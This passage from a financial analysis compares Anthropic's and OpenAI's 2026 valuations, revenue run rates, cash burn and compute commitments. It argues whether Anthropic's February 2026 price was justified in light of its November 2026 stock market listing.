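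OpenAI also needs far more cash from investors than Anthropic does. It used about $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, expected to use $25 billion that year and $57 billion in 2027, and did not expect to generate cash until 2030. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. A company that has to keep selling shares dilutes its investors, which should lower its multiple.

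The two companies' computing commitments are closer in size. Rolfes put OpenAI's at about $1.2 trillion in June, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's at $900.9 billion by November. But Anthropic's commitments were 11 times its annual revenue run rate, while OpenAI's were at least 36 times its own.

Rolfes considers OpenAI overpriced for the quality of its business. He scores AI companies from 0 to 10 on factors such as revenue quality and efficient use of capital, and gives Anthropic 8.2 and OpenAI 4.8. PitchBook chose the categories and their weights, so the scores are opinions. His table of multiples is more useful. In June, the data-software company Databricks had a multiple of 24.8 on a run rate of only $5.4 billion, and Elon Musk's xAI had a multiple of 78. Anthropic's multiple of 27 in February was therefore not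 unusual for a leading private AI company, although all of these companies could have been overpriced.

### The case for and against the price in February

Optimistic investors could justify the $380 billion valuation by pointing to Anthropic's chance of overtaking OpenAI. In December 2025, when Anthropic was still valued at $183 billion, Dario Amodei told Fortune it was "maybe even the most likely world" that its revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year (quoted in Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). Amodei had an interest in saying so, but he was right, and Anthropic passed OpenAI in less than six months. To investors who had thought this likely, a valuation less than half of OpenAI's would have looked like a bargain.

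Anthropic's own leaked forecasts gave sceptics a good argument. They projected revenue of up to $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027, which made the price 21 times 2026 sales and 7 times 2027 sales. Even if Anthropic met both forecasts, revenue would have to more than triple in about three years after 2027 to reach $186 billion. With a profit margin of 15%, it would have to grow more than fivefold after 2027.

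To justify the February price, Anthropic had to meet a forecast of very fast growth and then keep growing fast for years. That was a reasonable bet only for someone who thought the forecast was cautious. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was in fact nearly double the forecast for the whole year.

Doubts continued as the price rose. In June, The Next Web called Anthropic's expected second-quarter operating margin of 5% thin for a company seeking a near-trillion-dollar valuation. Buyers seem to have worried less. Garfinkle described "relentless" demand for the May round and "rabid" competition for existing Anthropic shares, while OpenAI shares were reportedly harder to sell.

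### Later prices

Run-rate revenue allows a comparison of all the later rounds with February's:

| Date | Company | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $300 billion | about $8.5 billion | 35 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | about $25 billion | 34 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
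| November 2026 | Anthropic (listing) | $1,490 billion | $81 billion | 18 |

The OpenAI run rate for 2026 is the lower end of Rolfes' range. The upper end, $33 billion, gives a multiple of 26 but includes growth that OpenAI still expected.

Anthropic priced its stock market listing on 18 November at $83 a share, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, cites a Financial Times valuation of $1.49 trillion, which includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Investors had ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

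*Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027. The stock market has therefore not yet tested OpenAI's higher multiple.

Anthropic's valuation rose 3.9-fold between February and the listing, while its run rate rose 5.8-fold. Revenue growth therefore accounts for more than all of the increase in valuation, and investors were paying about a third less for each dollar of revenue. Multiples normally fall as a company matures, because less of its growth lies ahead. After dilution, the February investors' shares were worth about 3.4 times what they had paid, already more than the threefold gain needed to earn 25% a year over five years.

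### Why the later price doesn't settle the question

A bet can pay off and still have been a bad one. Suppose that in February Anthropic had one chance in five of being worth $1.5 trillion by November, and would otherwise be worth $50 billion. The average outcome would have been:

0.2 × $1,500 billion + 0.8 × $50 billion = $340 billion

Paying $380 billion at those odds would have been a mistake, even with a one-in-five chance of looking brilliant in hindsight. Nobody knows the real odds, and one outcome is little evidence of what they were.

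The later buyers could also be wrong, because they too were betting on future profits, and market moods affect what they will pay. Dina reports that investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion over the summer, and that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies dominated by technology, had fallen 13% since early October. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, which valued Anthropic at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, which valued it at $1.75 trillion. That drop of about $260 billion was more than two-thirds of the company's February valuation, and no news about its revenue explained it.

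Revenue is better evidence than the share price, because customers don't buy more tokens when investors are optimistic. Revenue also gives the February investors a wide safety margin. Allowing for dilution, they would lose money only if Anthropic's valuation fell below about $440 billion. That is about 5.5 times October's run-rate revenue, less than a third of the multiple at the listing price.
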